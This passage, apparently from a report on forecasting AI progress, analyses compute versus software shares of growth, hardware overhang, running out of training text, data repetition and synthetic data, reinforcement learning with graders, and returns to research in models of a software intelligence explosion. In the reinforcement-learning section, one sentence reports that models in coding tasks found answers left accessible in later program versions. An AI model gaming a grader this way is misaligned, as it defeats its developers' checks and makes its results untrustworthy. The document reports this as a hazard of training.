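The 95 per cent interval for the growth of efficiency runs from 0.667 to 3.614, which gives a software share of 31 to 71 per cent if the growth in compute is held the same. The main weakness is the exponent of 0.454, which comes from only two families of models and seems to fall slightly at the top of the range. If the true exponent is lower, compute explains less of the growth in the horizon and the software share is larger.

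A share of 46 per cent describes the past, and it is easy to misuse in a forecast. If the growth of compute halves, the horizon grows 50 per cent more slowly in Whitfill and colleagues' model, because better algorithms come from experiments and experiments need compute. Simply halving the compute share of 54 per cent would give a slowdown of only 27 per cent. When they add human researchers to the model, the slowdown is still about 45 per cent. Under OpenAI's spending plans, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028, their model puts a horizon of one month in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. Because they assume that experiments, rather than researchers, limit progress, the model excludes from the start an explosion driven by software alone.

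Any single percentage also depends on assuming that ideas and compute simply multiply. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, suppose A and T both rise from 1 to 10, which raises capability from 1 to 100. If compute rises first, capability grows tenfold, and the better algorithm then multiplies it by ten again, so each gets half the credit. If the algorithm improves first, capability doesn't change until compute rises, so compute gets credit for the whole hundredfold gain. The more ideas depend on scale, the less meaningful it is to divide progress into a share from ideas and a share from compute.

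### When the idea comes late

Hardware can also improve faster than ideas. If chips keep improving while everyone uses a poor method, whoever finds a better one can immediately use years of gains in computing power. Forecasters call this unused potential a hardware overhang.

The Transformer shows roughly how large such a jump can be. Switching to it in 2017 was worth about a 77-fold increase in compute, or about three years of growth, since the training compute of notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year. If nobody had thought of the Transformer until 2023 and compute had grown anyway, the switch would have been worth about a 352-fold increase, or more than four years of growth at once.

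The second condition is doubtful, since investors bought so many AI chips partly because of what Transformers could do. An overhang is more likely when people build the hardware for some other purpose. AlexNet is the best historical example. Its makers trained it on two graphics chips that Nvidia had designed for video games, using a kind of neural network that dated from the 1980s. In the main image-recognition contest of 2012, its error rate was about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Unused hardware only partly explains this result, since the network also needed more than a million labelled photographs, and that collection hadn't existed a few years before.

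Reasoning models are a more recent case. According to an estimate on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, they were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Ho and Arden Berg estimate that the gain matched that from roughly ten times as much training compute, or about 1.6 years of growth at the same rate. Developers could run these models on chips they already had, although each answer took more computing.

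Most AI chips are already in use, but their owners can switch them to a new method by changing the software. The overhang is therefore the difference between what existing chips do now and what they could do with a better method, and nobody can measure it before finding that method.

A jump of this kind isn't an explosion, because progress returns to the pace set by new chips and further ideas once all the available hardware is using the new method. But if the late idea is the one that lets machines do AI research, the size of the jump determines how many machine researchers there are at the start. In that case, Moore's law matters more if Chalmers is right that software is the bottleneck, because hardware keeps getting cheaper while people search for the algorithm. At the long-run rate of growth in price-performance, the same money would buy 16 machine researchers instead of one after a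 ten-year delay.

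## Check whether training data can keep up

More compute makes a language model more capable only if its developers also have enough data to train it on. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) say in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text has grown by 3 per cent a year, while compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has grown fourfold a year.

### Why compute and data grow together

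Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A developer with more compute can enlarge the model, add text or do both. The full version of the 2022 formula for loss shows why one without the other soon stops helping:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the minimum error, A/N^α is the error from too small a model, and B/D^β is the error from too little text. If D stays fixed, even an infinitely large model still has the error B/D^β.

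To find the best way to divide compute between model size and training text, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and analysed the results in three ways. Each time, the best model size and the best amount of text both grew roughly with the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute therefore requires about ten times the text, compared with about three times under the 2020 scaling laws. Their model Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and beat it on a wide range of tasks. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which became the usual rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-analysis of the original data, reports that other researchers have replicated the finding that model size and text should grow at the same rate.

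Developers have since moved away from the rule, which gives the best model for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running it. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers "overtrain" them on far more text than the rule recommends. Meta's LLaMA-65B, released in February 2023, was trained on about 22 tokens per parameter, by Epoch AI's count. A year later, the smallest Llama 3 was trained on nearly 1,900. Among models that anyone can download, the ratio has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The optimum may also be lower than 20, since *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts it at 10 to 12, with no clear trend as compute grows.

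Overtraining makes the demand for text grow faster. A model trained with compute C on k tokens per parameter needs D = √(kC/6) tokens. If compute grows fivefold a year and k stays the same, demand grows 2.2-fold a year. If k also rises 3.1-fold a year, demand grows 3.9-fold.

### The stock of human text

The standard estimate of how much text exists comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which first projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The 2024 revision moved the date to 2028 because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be as useful as books and scientific papers, and because developers had found that they could train on the same text several times.

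The revised method starts from an estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95 per cent interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The method then counts only 10 to 40 per cent of this text as good enough to train on, but treats repeated use as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of 300 to 400 trillion tokens.

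The largest training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year and held 10 to 15 trillion tokens by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues combined that trend with a projection from compute and gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would reach the limit of available data between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Overtraining by a factor of five would bring the date forward by a year.

A quick calculation gives the same year as the median. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs 41 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the stock. Using the whole stock at the same ratio would take about a hundred times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, training runs will reach that size in 2.9 years, around 2028.

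The date depends little on the size of the stock. Doubling the stock would let compute grow another fourfold, which takes only ten months. Adding private messages and closed social networks might bring the total to three quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the date by only a year and a half, and it would gravely violate privacy. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

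The forecast has held up so far. Chan and colleagues still rely on it in 2026, writing that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. But progress would not stop as soon as the text was used up, because developers could keep training larger models on the same text. By the 2022 formula, this could bring gains equal to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off.

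### Training on the same text again

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained small models on the same text for up to 16 passes and compared them with models trained once on different amounts of fresh text. In the second pass, each token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of all the repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

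Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens and makes five passes over them. The 40 trillion repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, so the developer has the equivalent of 30 trillion tokens, three times the original stock. With ten passes on a heavily overtrained model, the equivalent is 55 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues made a similar allowance for repetition, so a forecaster who starts from their effective stock and adds a further allowance would count repetition twice.

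Beyond some point, more passes over the same data make the model worse, because it memorises particular passages at the expense of general patterns, which is called overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that each extra pass does more damage than the last, and that the damage is greater in larger models. With 500 million tokens of training data and the same compute budget, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes predicted text better than one with 700 million trained for ten.

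In Chai and Xiong's fits, the best use of half a billion tokens is to train a 164-million-parameter model for 5.3 passes. With a billion tokens, the best model has 297 million parameters and trains for 5.6 passes. By C ≈ 6ND, counting repeated tokens in D, doubling the text raises the compute worth using 3.8-fold. The square-root rule therefore still roughly holds when developers repeat their data.

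However, that ceiling depends on the training method. Kim and colleagues used only 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which discourages memorising by keeping a model's parameters small. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). Five models of 1.4 billion parameters together matched what the standard method would have achieved with 3.75 times as much text. By extrapolation, they estimate that infinitely many, infinitely large models would match it with 5.17 times as much. The standard method already repeated its data, so these gains come on top of repetition. Running many models takes a lot of compute, but they also trained one small model on the output of eight and kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

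Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, confirmed that using more compute on the same data need not make the result worse. With 100 million tokens of training data, an earlier method reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations. By adjusting the settings to each model's size and combining models in ensembles, they reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much.

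All these experiments were far smaller than leading developers' training runs. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves imply that the gain would persist with more text, but their largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens, and the largest training sets have thousands of times more.

### Text written by models

Developers can also have models write new training text in large quantities. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or over 36 trillion a year. But a model's writing mostly reflects what it has already learned. When developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, the text they produce becomes more uniform and less realistic, though mixing in human text reduces the damage.

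Rewriting human text brings a modest gain. The Stanford group behind the ensembles tested this in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026). They had an open model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia, then trained a smaller model on the originals and the rewrites. The benefit was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text, and further rewrites seemed unlikely to add much. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next was equivalent to having 1.80 times as much. The model that generated the text had learned from a far larger collection, so some of the gain may come from what it already knew. The researchers argue from further tests that this isn't the whole explanation.

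The table converts these gains into time, assuming that compute grows fivefold a year and that the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute.

| Method | Equivalent increase in text | Time gained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages and closed networks | 3× | 1.4 years | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Weight decay and ensembles, measured | 3.75× | 1.6 years | Kim and colleagues, 2025 |
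| Weight decay and ensembles, extrapolated | 5.17× | 2.0 years | Kim and colleagues, 2025 |
| Rewriting each document | 1.48× | 0.5 years | Kim and colleagues, 2026 |
| Inserting explanations | 1.80× | 0.7 years | Kim and colleagues, 2026 |

Even if the gains from private text, inserted explanations and ensembles (the last an extrapolation) all multiplied together, they would only move the date from 2028 to about 2032. Exponential growth in compute would eventually outgrow any fixed improvement in the use of text. To keep up, developers need a source of data that grows with compute.

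### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning provides such a source wherever a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, describe how it works for language models:

1. Someone writes a task and a grader. The task might be to fix a fault in a program, and the grader a set of tests that the corrected program should pass.
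2. The model attempts the task many times, for example 64 or 128. Its choice of tokens is partly random, so the attempts differ.
3. The grader scores every attempt.
4. Training changes the model's parameters so that the choices made in successful attempts become more likely. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing.
5. The improved model tries again. It now sometimes solves tasks that were out of reach, and developers can drop those that it solves about 70 per cent of the time.

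This turns compute into data because a model can learn from even a rare success, and more attempts make a success more likely. If a model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, 64 attempts have a 73 per cent chance of producing at least one solution, and 128 attempts have a 92 per cent chance. No person had to write the solution, and developers can also use it as ordinary training text for other models.

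Grading a model's attempts adds information that rewriting text does not. When a model rewrites a false statement, the result is still false, but a failed test provides a training signal about something the model got wrong. In games, the rules determine the result, so DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself. Tests and proof checkers can grade code and mathematics in the same way, so the supply of graded attempts in those fields can grow with compute.

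Good tasks then become the scarce input. Most cost $200 to $2,000 each to make, and the company Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute to train on each one. Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on tasks and their simulated settings in one year, according to a 2025 news report that Barber and Denain cite. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between half a million and five million tasks. Each task also needs a grader that the model can't fool. In some coding tasks, models found the answer in later versions of the program that the task's makers had left accessible, and training on those successes teaches models to cheat.

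It is much less certain that skills learned this way carry over to fields without quick checks. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Developers also increasingly buy simulated office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. This is indirect evidence that transfer is limited, since they would have little reason to buy it if practice at mathematics and code were enough. METR's finding that time horizons grow at similar rates in different fields is compatible with transfer, but also with developers having trained models separately for each field.

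Developers can extend the method by having another model grade answers against written criteria. The grades are only as good as the grader's judgement, and METR found that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Until someone measures strong transfer between fields, a forecaster should ask how long a reliable check takes and what it costs in each field.

### When a check takes weeks

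Suppose a software test takes ten seconds and an experiment on living cells takes three weeks. A developer with a thousand computers can grade a million programs in under three hours. A laboratory that runs a thousand experiments at a time needs 58 years to grade a million biological predictions. Doubling the speed of chips might halve the time needed to grade the programs, but it would not make the cells grow faster.

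A larger laboratory could run more experiments at once, but if each round depends on the results of the last, it can still complete only 17 rounds a year. Biological results are also noisy, and the laboratory needs four times as many measurements to halve the random error in an average.

A more intelligent system can make up for some of this by choosing better experiments. Finding the best of a million drugs takes 20 rounds, or 60 weeks, if each round rules out half the remaining candidates, but six rounds, or 18 weeks, if each rules out nine-tenths. Accurate simulations could replace some rounds. For this reason *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than drug development or particle physics. But researchers have to check a simulation against real experiments before they can trust it, and a model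 trained on an inaccurate simulation learns its errors.

Slow feedback therefore brings back the shortage of data that checkable answers had removed. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to learn from the real world, including from experiments, to surpass human knowledge of it. The supply of such data depends on laboratories, instruments and the speed of natural processes, none of which follow Moore's law.

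AI research is closer to software than to biology. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helps, although an idea that works only in a full-sized training run takes months to check. A feedback loop could therefore continue in AI research after human text runs out, while progress in medicine still had to wait for experiments. The resulting systems might be far better at designing AI than at anything they had to learn from slow experiments.

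## Estimate how much more research each improvement takes

Even where AI can test its ideas quickly, good ideas may get harder to find. Solomonoff's equations and Yudkowsky's series both leave this out. A forecaster needs to know how fast the research required for each improvement grows in practice, and the chip industry has a long record to estimate this from.

### Eighteen times the research for the same doubling

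*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), gives the best-known measurement. The economists added up what the main chip makers and their equipment suppliers spent on research each year from 1971 to 2014. To correct for the rising cost of hiring researchers, they divided each year's total by the wages of highly educated workers, which gave an effective number of researchers. Chip density kept doubling every two years, but the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about 7 per cent a year, so each researcher in 2014 contributed an eighteenth as much to Moore's law as one in 1971. The economists found the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity in every other industry they examined.

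The weak point in these estimates is the measure of research. The economists wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, for example, but dropped it because they couldn't measure all the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Chips pose a similar problem because advances in optics and chemistry also helped improve them. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) mentions critics who argue that reasonable changes to the definition of research alter the results, especially for Moore's law.

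Thorstad uses the 18-fold figure to argue against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

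Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make whoever does the research. He grants machines one advantage, which is that they are much better than humans at mastering the growing stock of knowledge researchers need before they can add to it. But he expects even a small decline in productivity to become very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

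### What the figure does to a speed explosion

The machines' speed also compounds. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* puts the increase in researchers at 25-fold, but objects that chips became about 32 million times as dense over the same period. The latest doubling therefore added about 32 million times as much density as the first, for only 25 times the effort.

Neither Thorstad nor Bloom and colleagues calculated what the 18-fold figure would mean for a speed explosion, but the sum is short. At one doubling every two years, the 43 years from 1971 to 2014 contain 21.5 doublings. If the work grew by the same factor each time, that factor was

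18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14

So each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Now suppose, as Yudkowsky did, that machines do the research and that every doubling of the technology also doubles their speed. The first doubling takes two years. The second takes 1.14 times as much work at twice the speed, which is 0.57 times as long, and every later interval shrinks by the same factor:

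2 + 1.14 + 0.65 + 0.37 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 4.7 years

The runaway arrives eight months later than in the original series, which adds up to four years. Other rates of increase give these results:

| Extra work per doubling | Increase in work over 21.5 doublings | Each interval compared with the last | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 0.50 | 4 years |
| 14% | 18× | 0.57 | 4.7 years |
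| 16% | 25× | 0.58 | 4.8 years |
| 50% | 6,100× | 0.75 | 8 years |
| 100% | 3,000,000× | 1.00 | never |

The research behind Moore's law would have had to grow about three-million-fold to cancel the feedback completely, so the 18-fold figure doesn't rule out the speed explosion. How researchers are counted hardly matters here, because no plausible recount would raise the figure to three million.

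Thorstad has a better case if doubling the technology less than doubles the machines' research output. The machines need to become only 14 per cent more productive with each doubling to keep pace with the rising difficulty. But suppose each doubling adds a fixed amount to their speed, so that they work at 1, 2, 3 and then 4 times the original pace. Thompson and colleagues found this kind of linear gain in chess and weather forecasting. The time each doubling takes then shrinks from two years to about eight months by the seventh doubling. After that it lengthens, reaching two years again at the 25th, because difficulty that grows exponentially eventually outruns any linear gain.

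The sum also leaves out nearly everything except the time spent thinking. It implies that after 21.5 doublings the machines would complete the next one in about six minutes, but making and installing new chips takes months. Bloom and colleagues counted researchers, but each new generation of chips also needs capital, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Physical limits would also interfere. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Shrinking them to the width of one atom would fit a hundred times as many on a flat chip, which is fewer than seven doublings. Finally, the sum assumes that machines do all the research.

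### Jones's equation and the meaning of r

Economists have a standard equation for the general case. Charles Jones, one of the four economists behind the chip study, published it in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of a technology whose level is A. I is the amount of research under way at a given time, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The two exponents describe two different obstacles:

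- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once the technology is four times as good.
- λ measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them pursue the same ideas or wait for one another's results.

The returns to research effort, r, combine the two:

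r = λ / β

This ratio, r, is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, the total done so far. When λ = 1, the equation makes A^β proportional to cumulative research, so doubling that total multiplies A by 2^(1/β). With β = 0.5, A quadruples, which is two doublings, so r is 2. Cumulative research can double without any increase in staff. A field that has employed a hundred people for ten years doubles its total by employing the same number for ten more.

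A feedback loop appears when the technology supplies its own researchers. Suppose A measures how many copies of an AI researcher a fixed stock of chips can run, so that research labour I is proportional to A, and suppose no effort is duplicated. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(1 − β). Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(1 − β), and so the next doubling time is multiplied by

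2^(β − 1) = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table applies this rule to three values of r, with a first doubling that takes one year.

| r | Each doubling time compared with the last | First five doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1, 1.19, 1.41, 1.68, 2.00 | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 1, 0.79, 0.63, 0.50, 0.40 | 4.4 years |

At r = 1.5, the doubling times add up to 4.8 years, at which point the model reaches infinity. At r = 0.8, AI keeps improving itself without limit, but more and more slowly. A loop with r below 1 also begins with a speedup, so evidence that AI speeds up AI research is not by itself evidence of an explosion.

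Duplicated effort changes the pace of the loop but not whether it speeds up or slows down. With λ included, the multiplier becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), which is below 1 whenever r is above 1. If r is 1.5 and λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after 7.7 years instead of 4.8.

In these terms, the chip industry had an r of about 5, since density doubled 21.5 times while research effort doubled 4.2 times. Putting 5.2 into the formula reproduces the factor of 0.57 from the speed explosion above. For the American economy as a whole, r was only about 0.27. According to Erdil and colleagues, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. No single value of r fits both cases, so a forecast of AI needs an estimate for AI itself. The estimate for software matters most, because software can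 improve without new factories.

### Estimates for software

The most detailed data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose volunteers test every proposed change by having versions of the program play each other. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024, and converted strength into efficiency by treating a gain of 99 Elo points as equal to a doubling of computing power. They measured research by the number of tests the volunteers' computers completed each day. They then looked for the values of λ and β that made the observed history most likely. Their statistical model allows for sudden jumps because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when it adopted a small neural network.

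Their best estimate of r is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. They put β at 0.48 and λ at 0.39, so doubling the number of tests made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. If Stockfish's efficiency fed back into its own testing at these values, progress would slow gradually, with each doubling of efficiency taking 6 per cent longer than the last.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research would have given the opposite answer. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and its testing by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4. This simpler method works when research and technology have both been growing exponentially for a long time. Otherwise it can be badly wrong, because steady research also produces progress. If a hundred people work on a program for ten years and improve it, the growth rate of research is zero, and the method makes r infinite.

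Most fields lack such detailed records. For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people who had published papers on the subject:

- In computer vision, efficiency doubled every 9 months from 2012 to 2022.
- In reinforcement learning, the amount of practice needed to learn a task halved every 11 months from 2015 to 2019.
- For SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true, they assumed a doubling every two years.
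- In linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, efficiency rose ninefold in twenty years.

Erdil and colleagues started from a very wide range of possible values for r, with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and used the single observation in each field to narrow it. The resulting medians were all above 1. The highest, 3.5 for SAT solvers, is also the least trustworthy, because they inferred the two-year doubling time from another group's finding that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware, and used Moore's law to estimate the hardware's share.

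Tadepalli lists two more estimates, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025. They measured research by the number of published papers and found an r of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

Tadepalli himself divides growth in efficiency by growth in the research staff of leading AI companies. He wants to know how many machine researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, so he gives most weight to the cost of running models rather than training them. Pooling four sources, he puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or 2.5-fold, and staff growth at 0.86, or 2.4-fold:

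r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

His 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and r is above 1 in 56 per cent of his simulations. (His model of an explosion has a second condition, on how quickly AI takes over research tasks that people now do.)

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has produced two estimates. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how quickly software doubled in several fields with how quickly research grew. They put r between 1 and 4 and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden then set out a series of corrections. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when the AI has improved enough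 to be worth twice as many copies.

| Step | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Start from training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes each model more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the first stage of training, such as reasoning (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for new methods at ever larger scales (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
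| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in vision. One gives a doubling every 9 months. The other, OpenAI's comparison with AlexNet, gives a doubling every 16 months, but it holds capability fixed and so leaves out ideas that became useful only on larger machines. Some correction of this kind is necessary because much of the Transformer's advantage depended on scale.

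Davidson and Houlden's final value for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They treat equal percentage changes within that range as equally likely, which gives a 58 per cent probability that r is above 1. The central value depends heavily on their judgement. In the second step, they chose a factor of 2 when small experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 would have given a final value of 1.0, which is the threshold, and using 2.5 would have given 1.5.

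| Software | Measure of research | Central r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | tests run per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | published authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | published authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers | published authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
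| Linear programming | published authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models | papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill, in Tadepalli |
| Computer vision | papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill, in Tadepalli |
| Efficiency of AI models | staff of AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| AI software | growth of research in several fields | – | 1–4 | Forethought, Eth and Davidson |
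| AI software, fixed hardware | researchers, with corrections | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought, Davidson and Houlden |

Most of the central values are above 1, but they are far from independent. The nine-month doubling time for computer vision is an input to Erdil and colleagues' estimate for that field, Tadepalli's pooled figure and the start of Davidson and Houlden's chain. The chess estimate has the best data and is the only one with a central value below 1. But it measures the return on computer tests, so it is weaker evidence of what additional thinkers would have achieved with the same tests.

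Even if r starts above 1, it may not stay there. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best that is physically possible. They very roughly estimate that this limit is 6 to 16 factors of ten away. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 factors of ten away, r drops below 1 after about a 70-fold improvement. Progress speeds up until then and slows down afterwards. If r starts at 3.6 instead, progress speeds up for nearly eight factors of ten. Estimating how large an explosion would be therefore requires estimates of both r and the distance to the limits.

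### Why the estimates are fragile

Every estimate of r depends on what the researcher counts as progress and what counts as research. Tadepalli's four sources for efficiency show how much the first choice matters. Dividing each of them separately by the same growth in staff gives very different results:

| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year, in logarithms | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models, hardware removed | 1.17 | 1.36 |
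| Training compute for language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training compute for computer vision | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Gains in training that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The figure in the last row comes from experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt old language models. If it were the right measure for a world with fixed hardware, software alone could not drive an explosion. But it leaves out better data and every innovation since 2023, so it is probably much too low. Tadepalli finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, more than learning all the other inputs together.

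The measure of research is just as open to dispute. The staff of leading AI companies has more than doubled each year, but those companies also use ideas from universities, where research has grown more slowly. If the whole relevant community grew half as fast as company staff, Tadepalli's r would double to 2.1. Counting experiment compute as research lowers r instead. By Epoch AI's count, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, a growth rate of 1.10 in natural logarithms. If experiment compute grows at that pace and counts as much as staff, research grows by 0.98 a year, and r falls to 0.94. Both measures are defensible, but they put r on opposite sides of the threshold.

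Headcount also becomes a less accurate measure of research effort as AI takes over some of the work. If a company doubles its researchers while AI agents double what each of them gets done, research effort has grown fourfold, but headcount has only doubled, which is half the growth on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of r based on headcount would then be twice the true value.

A more basic difficulty is that research and technology have nearly always grown together. When two quantities both rise along smooth exponential curves, many explanations fit. Erdil and colleagues show this using Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy, where the correlation between research effort and productivity is 0.974. As a result, 67 years of records can separate λ from β only about as well as three independent observations could. The data can't even rule out that λ is zero (p = 0.13), which would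 mean that additional research had no effect on growth.

The ratio of the two exponents, r, is easier to estimate than either alone, and if λ is above zero, Erdil and colleagues get a fairly precise r of 0.25 for the economy. But r isn't enough to predict what happens when research suddenly increases, as it would if millions of AI researchers started work. For example, research and technology might always have doubled together in two fields, making r 1 in both, even though λ and β are both 1 in the first field and both 0.2 in the second. The fields' histories would look identical, but if the number of researchers suddenly rose tenfold, progress would become ten times as fast in the first field and only 1.6 times as fast in the second.

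Progress can also increase the amount of research. People join a field because it is making progress, as they did in AI after ChatGPT, and a statistical fit can then make it look as if the new researchers caused that progress. The usual remedy is to find something that changed the amount of research for an unrelated reason, such as a funding rule, and see whether progress changed too. Erdil and colleagues found nothing suitable in computer chess. Even their result for Stockfish, where the link between testing and progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), could therefore change if someone found a way to control for this effect.

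Of the factors that grew alongside the number of researchers, computing power is the most troublesome, because researchers in all these fields have had more of it almost every year. Some of the progress that these estimates attribute to additional researchers may be due to the additional experiments they could run. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by lowering r from 4 to 3. They chose this correction by judgement, since nobody has a long record of AI research on a fixed stock of chips.

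## Test whether research can speed up on fixed hardware

Suppose a laboratory replaced its thousand human researchers with a million tireless AI researchers of the same ability, but got no more chips. How much faster would its research go? Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest that a question like this may be the most important one about the future of AI, and note that experts disagree wildly about the answer.

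They disagree mainly about the role of experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. Researchers can't reliably predict whether a change to a training method will help, so they have to try it. To test a new optimizer, for example, they train small models with and without it, repeating the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. They then repeat the comparison at larger sizes to check that the gain persists. This work uses far more computing power than training the finished models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models. In the imagined laboratory, a million researchers would share the chips that a thousand used before, so each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments, even if running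 the researchers took none.

### The ceiling on speed

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. The usual one for this problem has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Let K be experiment compute and L research labour, both equal to 1 at the start. The speed of research is then

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

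At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher σ is, the more easily extra researchers make up for missing chips. The two halves are weights that set how much each input matters at the start.

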